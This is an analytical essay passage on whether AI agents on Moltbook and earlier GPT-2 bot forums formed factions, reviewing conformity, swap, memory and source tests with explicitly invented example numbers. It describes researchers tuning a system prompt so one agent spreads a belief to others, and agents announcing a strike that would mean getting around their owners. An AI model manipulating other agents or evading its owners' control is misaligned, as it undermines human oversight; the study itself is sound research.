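The contact test can miss inherited behaviour. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes running the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiment on language models. In the original, a volunteer answered an easy visual question after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Volunteers went along with the group in about 32% of these trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). In the version for language models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B ignored the false majority when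 its prompt only described the task, but conformed when the prompt named the experiment. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed with either prompt.

Naming the experiment presumably brought out a pattern that gpt-oss-120B had learned from accounts of Asch's work, since the name gave no information about the right answer. A forum could also bring out learned patterns. An agent that never mentions religion when alone might start preaching when it sees a board full of sermons, because it has read about many religions and now has a reason to imitate one. An investigator should therefore also run the agent alone with a description of the forum in its prompt, but without other agents' posts.

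How to interpret the memory test depends on whose memory the investigator erased. If one agent forgets the group and rejoins because of the other members' posts, the group is sustaining itself. If the same religion reappears after every agent has forgotten it and the old posts are gone, the agents were probably disposed to invent it, and their shared history mattered little.

Agents also store information in more than one place. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six agents work on a shared coding project and gave one of them a system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads first) designed to spread a belief. That agent could only send messages. At the end, the researchers warned the agents that their working text was about to disappear and gave them a last chance to write in a memory file. They counted an agent as converted only if its file clearly advocated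 the belief.

In one run, a love of whales spread through the group, and the agents founded a "cetacean acoustic preservation project". They recorded it in their files, so erasing only the working text would have left the belief in place. Later enthusiasts picked up the cause from other agents, but the first agent got it from a prompt that the researchers had refined over several rounds until it spread well. A belief can therefore spread from agent to agent and still originate in someone's instructions.

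### A swap test with invented numbers

Suppose the cyclist and car bots imagined in the first section share a forum that shows "Cyclist" or "Driver" beside each account's name. An investigator collects 1,000 comments by cyclist bots and 1,000 by car bots. The cyclist bots answer each comment twice, once with the author's true label and once with the other label. Before each reply, the investigator restores the bot's memory to the same saved state, so that earlier replies can't affect the new one.

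The table gives invented results for two such forums.

| Who wrote the comment | Label shown | Hostile replies, forum A | Hostile replies, forum B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist bot | Cyclist (true) | 4% | 4% |
| Cyclist bot | Driver (switched) | 4% | 10% |
| Car bot | Driver (true) | 30% | 30% |
| Car bot | Cyclist (switched) | 30% | 24% |

A visitor sees only the true labels, so the two forums look identical. In both, cyclist bots are hostile to 30% of the car bots' comments and 4% of one another's.

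In forum A, switching the labels makes no difference, so the whole gap comes from what the car bots write. In forum B, the label has an effect of its own:

label effect = ½ × [(10 − 4) + (30 − 24)] = 6 points

The rest comes from the wording of the comments, which the investigator finds by comparing the two kinds of comment under the same label:

wording effect = ½ × [(24 − 4) + (30 − 10)] = 20 points

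So under a quarter of the apparent hostility in forum B is directed at drivers as a group. The investigator needs many replies to detect this. With 1,000 replies in each row, the standard error of the label effect (roughly, how far chance typically moves it) is about 1.1 points. With 50 replies in each row, it is about 5 points, so a 6-point effect could easily be due to chance.

A label effect doesn't prove that the cyclist bots learned to dislike the car bots on the forum. Real cyclists complain about drivers too, so a bot fine-tuned on their posts might react to the word "driver" anywhere, including in a label. The investigator should therefore repeat the test with copies of the bots saved on the first day. If the label effect is 6 points in both versions, the bots had it before they joined the forum. If it is zero on the first day and 6 points a month later, something on the forum probably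 caused it, provided that nobody changed the bots' instructions in between.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* cites a similar experiment with people, a 1990 variant of Asch's. In public, 58% of participants conformed when the majority giving the wrong answer belonged to their own group, and 8% when it belonged to another group.

Replacing the whole message, rather than just its label, is a cruder check of whether an agent reads what it answers. The Markov chain bots of 2015 would have failed it, but almost any language model with the message in its prompt would pass.

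### What the tests say about r/SubSimulatorGPT2

Nobody ran these tests on r/SubSimulatorGPT2, but disumbrationist's account of the design is detailed enough to predict most of the results. The bots had their communities' markers before any contact with each other, because disumbrationist finished fine-tuning them before they posted. Replacing a comment would have changed the reply to it, but switching only the name on the comment would have had no effect if, as disumbrationist's description implies, the prompts contained no account names.

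The memory test would not have applied to the bots, because they had no memory to erase. Nor would the cost test, because they had nothing they could give up for one another. The person who made the training files could easily have traced a marker.

r/SubSimulatorGPT2 is a useful baseline because its bots talked like rival groups but almost certainly had no factions. If a measure finds factions there, it is detecting language the bots inherited.

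### Crustafarianism

According to Ning Li, the first Crustafarian post appeared on 29 January at 20:40 UTC. It announced that the Church of Molt was open, that 63 prophet seats remained and that "the Claw" had reached forth from the depths. The religion therefore had its name, organisation and central image before anyone else joined. Its theme also predates Moltbook, since OpenClaw began as a lobster-themed assistant called Clawdbot and was briefly renamed Moltbot. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that the religion also taught that consciousness was a kind of molting and that an agent's memory could survive through backups of SOUL.md, the file in which OpenClaw stores an agent's personality. Any agent on Moltbook could have assembled much of this from its own software.

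It is less clear who assembled it. In a 30 January post that ForkLog reproduces, the founding agent's owner, who posts as rk, wrote that the agent had designed the faith while he slept and that he "woke up to 43 prophets". Alexander doubted this and suspected either direct guidance or a standing instruction to keep working on the religion.

Ning Li tried to settle such questions from timing. An agent that posts only when OpenClaw wakes it should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who steps in makes them uneven. His measure is

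CoV = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ mean interval

An agent that waits 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18. One that waits 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same mean wait but a CoV of about 1.3. Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were human-influenced. The first account to post about Crustafarianism was in the human-influenced group.

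Uneven timing may show that somebody prompted the agent to post, but not who thought of the lobsters. Li's measure was also not significantly related to signs of human involvement in the posts, such as promotional language. The founding post's absurd humour, which Li says looks human, is weak evidence, since a GPT-2 bot on r/SubSimGPT2Interactive apparently came up with the Imperial Haiku Commission.

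Even if rk's story is true, it shows only that an agent founded a religion without human help. One agent writing a doctrine overnight and others accepting its invitation isn't quite a group formed by interaction. The verses that later prophets added to the scripture come closer, since the prophets wrote them in response to the founder's.

Moltbook's restart on 3 February also resembled a memory test, but it reset the agents' logins and left their memories intact on their owners' computers. The site had been offline for about 44 hours after the security breach, and owners had to reconnect their agents when it returned. Crustafarian posts fell from 0.51% of the total to 0.18%. The drop is better evidence of which owners came back than of how memory affects the faction. The share could also have fallen because other posts grew faster, and Li reports a surge of advertising after the restart.

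Li treats the shutdown as the main confirmation of his timing measure, but his accounts of it conflict. He writes in one passage that irregular agents came back first and made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, and in another that the regular agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before the human operators did. Until he resolves this, his classification of the founder is only a modest reason to doubt rk.

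The religion had few members. *Agents in the Wild* counts 153 posts and 51 subscribers in its submolt. Alexander estimated that, after three days, Crustafarianism and Emergence had followings in the double or, at most, triple digits.

Platform-wide data also make a close-knit church unlikely. In a network of 22,620 agents, Ning Li found only 371 pairs who had commented on each other's posts. If all 51 subscribers had commented on one another's posts, they alone would have made 1,275 pairs. The data don't rule out a smaller clique, since ten agents would make only 45 pairs.

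Alexander suggested a good test of whether a religion has "real effects". If it forbade its members to use tools on the Sabbath, would they stop using them in their ordinary work, to their owners' annoyance? The church got a website, which Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* cites as an example of agents acting outside the forum. But rk says his own agent built the site, so it doesn't show that the other members did anything together.

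### Emergence and the strikers

Emergence fails the contact test more clearly. Alexander groups it with Spiralism, a family of flowery AI faiths about awakening that chatbots were already producing in conversations with people before Moltbook opened. An agent running on a similar model could have talked this way without reading anything by TokhyAgent.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found much the same vocabulary while looking for something else. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite prompts designed to spread beliefs, keeping the versions that spread best. The prompts tended to fill up with consciousness, persistence, resonance and science-fiction role-play, whatever the belief. The researchers suggest that models may associate these themes with the spread of ideas. Two agents that sound like fellow believers may therefore just be running on models with the same association.

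The strikers also seem to have inherited their politics. An owner who names an agent DialecticalBot has probably given it some Marxism, and the language of strikes is common on the web. But their plan makes it unusually easy to test whether they would accept a disadvantage for their cause, because it requires switching to a different model on a set date. An agent that did so would probably have to use a worse model for a day. It would also have to remember the plan for a month and get around its owner, who normally chooses the model.

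Alexander said beforehand that even a small strike would make him take Moltbook more seriously. Three agents announced one, but that is weak evidence of a faction because agents can announce a strike without giving anything up. The largest dataset, in *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), ends on 28 February, the day before the announced strike.

### Whether Moltbook's agents changed one another

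Agents can form group behaviour through interaction only if they affect one another, and researchers have looked for such effects across the whole platform. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, come closest to a published swap test. Each time an agent commented on a post, they measured whether the 20 posts it wrote afterwards were closer in meaning to that post than the 20 it had written before. For comparison, they did the same with a random post from the same day that the agent had not answered.

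On average, the agents moved no closer to the posts they had answered, and the results looked much the same for random posts. They also didn't shift towards whatever had earned them upvotes. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that an agent's direction comes from its model or its initial prompt.

This is good evidence against widespread influence, but less informative about factions. The method works only for agents with long posting records, and it measures what they write about, not how they treat one another. It also averages over the whole platform, so if fifty agents had become devoted to each other, the average would hardly have moved.

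Feng and colleagues reached a different conclusion using a month of data on 148,000 agents. They compared agents' posts with their public self-descriptions before and after each agent's most upvoted post. For 71% of 9,214 agents, the posts matched the self-description less closely afterwards, which they interpret as a response to social reward.

There are other explanations. An agent's match with its description was already declining with time, from 0.509 on its first day to 0.476 on its seventh. A bigger problem is the flood of posts for "mbc-20", a token-trading scheme, which were mostly lines of code. These made up 57% of the posts in the dataset, not counting comments, and 356,389 appeared on 9 February alone. An agent that joined in would suddenly look nothing like its description, however many upvotes it had. Feng and colleagues don't mention leaving these posts out of the comparison.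 Li, Li and Zhou shuffled the upvotes among an agent's posts to see what chance would produce, which makes their result on feedback more convincing.

The mbc-20 flood may also have provoked group solidarity. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about it in submolts devoted to other topics. Of these, 305 were complaints, some from submolts that the flood had not reached. Feng and colleagues describe this as agents enforcing their communities' norms. But anyone whose feed fills with code might complain, and the complaints were more about the posts than about a rival group. They were also rare, at about one for every 2,000 mbc-20 posts. To find a faction here, an investigator would have to show that agents treated the traders worse in threads unrelated to trading.

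The same researchers found that hostility spread within threads. When an opening post attacked another agent, 13.7% of the comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% otherwise. r/SubSimulatorGPT2 might well have produced a similar figure, since a bot with an insult in its prompt is likely to write another. The swap test would distinguish agents joining a fight from agents defending a friend.

Evidence of group identity also appeared early. *Agents in the Wild* reports that 47–67% of posts mentioned identity in the first two days, when agents were introducing themselves, and only 14% from the fifth day on. If the agents had built their group identities through contact, I'd expect these mentions to become more common over time. The paper leaves open whether the agents shared beliefs or were repeating patterns from their training.

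The best example of one agent changing another is a small one. AI-Noon, whose owner used it for reminders of Islamic prayer times, wrote about *ikhlas* and *riya*, Arabic terms for sincerity and showing off. Another agent, Eudaemon_0, adopted the distinction and then mentioned it everywhere. Alexander had seen no other agent do anything like this. He guessed that a messaging app made by Eudaemon_0's owner was keeping AI-Noon's words permanently in Eudaemon_0's prompt.

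If so, Eudaemon_0 picked up a lasting marker through interaction, which the GPT-2 bots could not do. AI-Noon had probably inherited the same marker from its job. Two agents that share a favourite phrase aren't a faction, but they might start to look like one if a few more joined and the group showed some sign of favouritism.

### Tracing agents to their owners

Moltbook links each agent to its owner's Twitter account, so researchers can at least attempt the source test. Luo and colleagues compared 10,659 agents with their owners on 43 features, including topics, political leaning, mood and punctuation. Agents resembled their own owners more than random owners on 37 of the features. The resemblance was weak, with a typical correlation of about 0.07 (1 would be a perfect match), perhaps partly because the study had at most ten tweets per owner.

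Agents without a public self-description still resembled their owners. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use, but an owner who leaves the public description blank may have written detailed private instructions.

The source test is harder to apply when owners give their agents private instructions. Agents that all talk about cryptocurrency may have owners who all trade it, even though no one told the agents to form a group. Outsiders can't see the instructions, so failing to find a marker's source doesn't show that the agents invented it.

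Ning Li traced one phrase, "my human", to SKILL.md, Moltbook's instructions to agents, which suggested sharing "something you helped your human with today". Agents used the phrase for their owners, and it appeared in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown. It could be mistaken for the slang of a group with its own outlook.

### How far the GPT-2 precedent goes

Alexander pointed out that AIs learn a great deal from Reddit, so they should be good at imitating Redditors, and he cited r/SubredditSimulator as proof. r/SubSimulatorGPT2 is better evidence, because its bots could read the comments they answered. Such models would talk about "us" and "them" on a Reddit-like site even if no new faction had formed, so that talk is weak evidence of one.

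An invented example shows how weak. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain submolt contains a faction formed by its agents. Suppose too that tribal talk turns up in 95% of submolts with such a faction and in 80% of those without one. Seeing the talk should raise the observer's estimate only to

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 5.9%

If a swap test finds a label effect that was absent on the first day, and this happens in 50% of submolts with a faction and 2% of those without, the same calculation gives about a 57% chance that the submolt has a faction.

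The reasons for ruling out factions on r/SubSimulatorGPT2 came from its design. Its bots had no stored memory, tools or goals, and a script chose whom they answered. Most of these reasons don't apply to Moltbook or its successors, so we can't infer from the GPT-2 bots that a faction is unlikely there. An OpenClaw agent can record that another agent helped it, look for that agent's posts and help it in return the next week. It can also use a private messaging app that outsiders can't read.

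Agents' contacts on Moltbook already show some signs of structure. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) compares the site's network with randomly rewired versions in which every agent keeps the same number of connections, and finds patterns that differences in activity alone can't explain. But the network runs through a few busy hubs, which the feed may have created by showing everyone the same posts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the site's first three and a half days, raises the possibility that agents have a social life unlike ours, which counts of replies and returned comments could miss.

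Most of this research also describes a platform that was days or weeks old. Alexander thought that Moltbook's agents were far better at founding things than at continuing them, because the best models could then complete only tasks that take a person up to about four hours. He expected that limit to double every five months, and thought that within a few years agents might carry out strikes, not just announce them.
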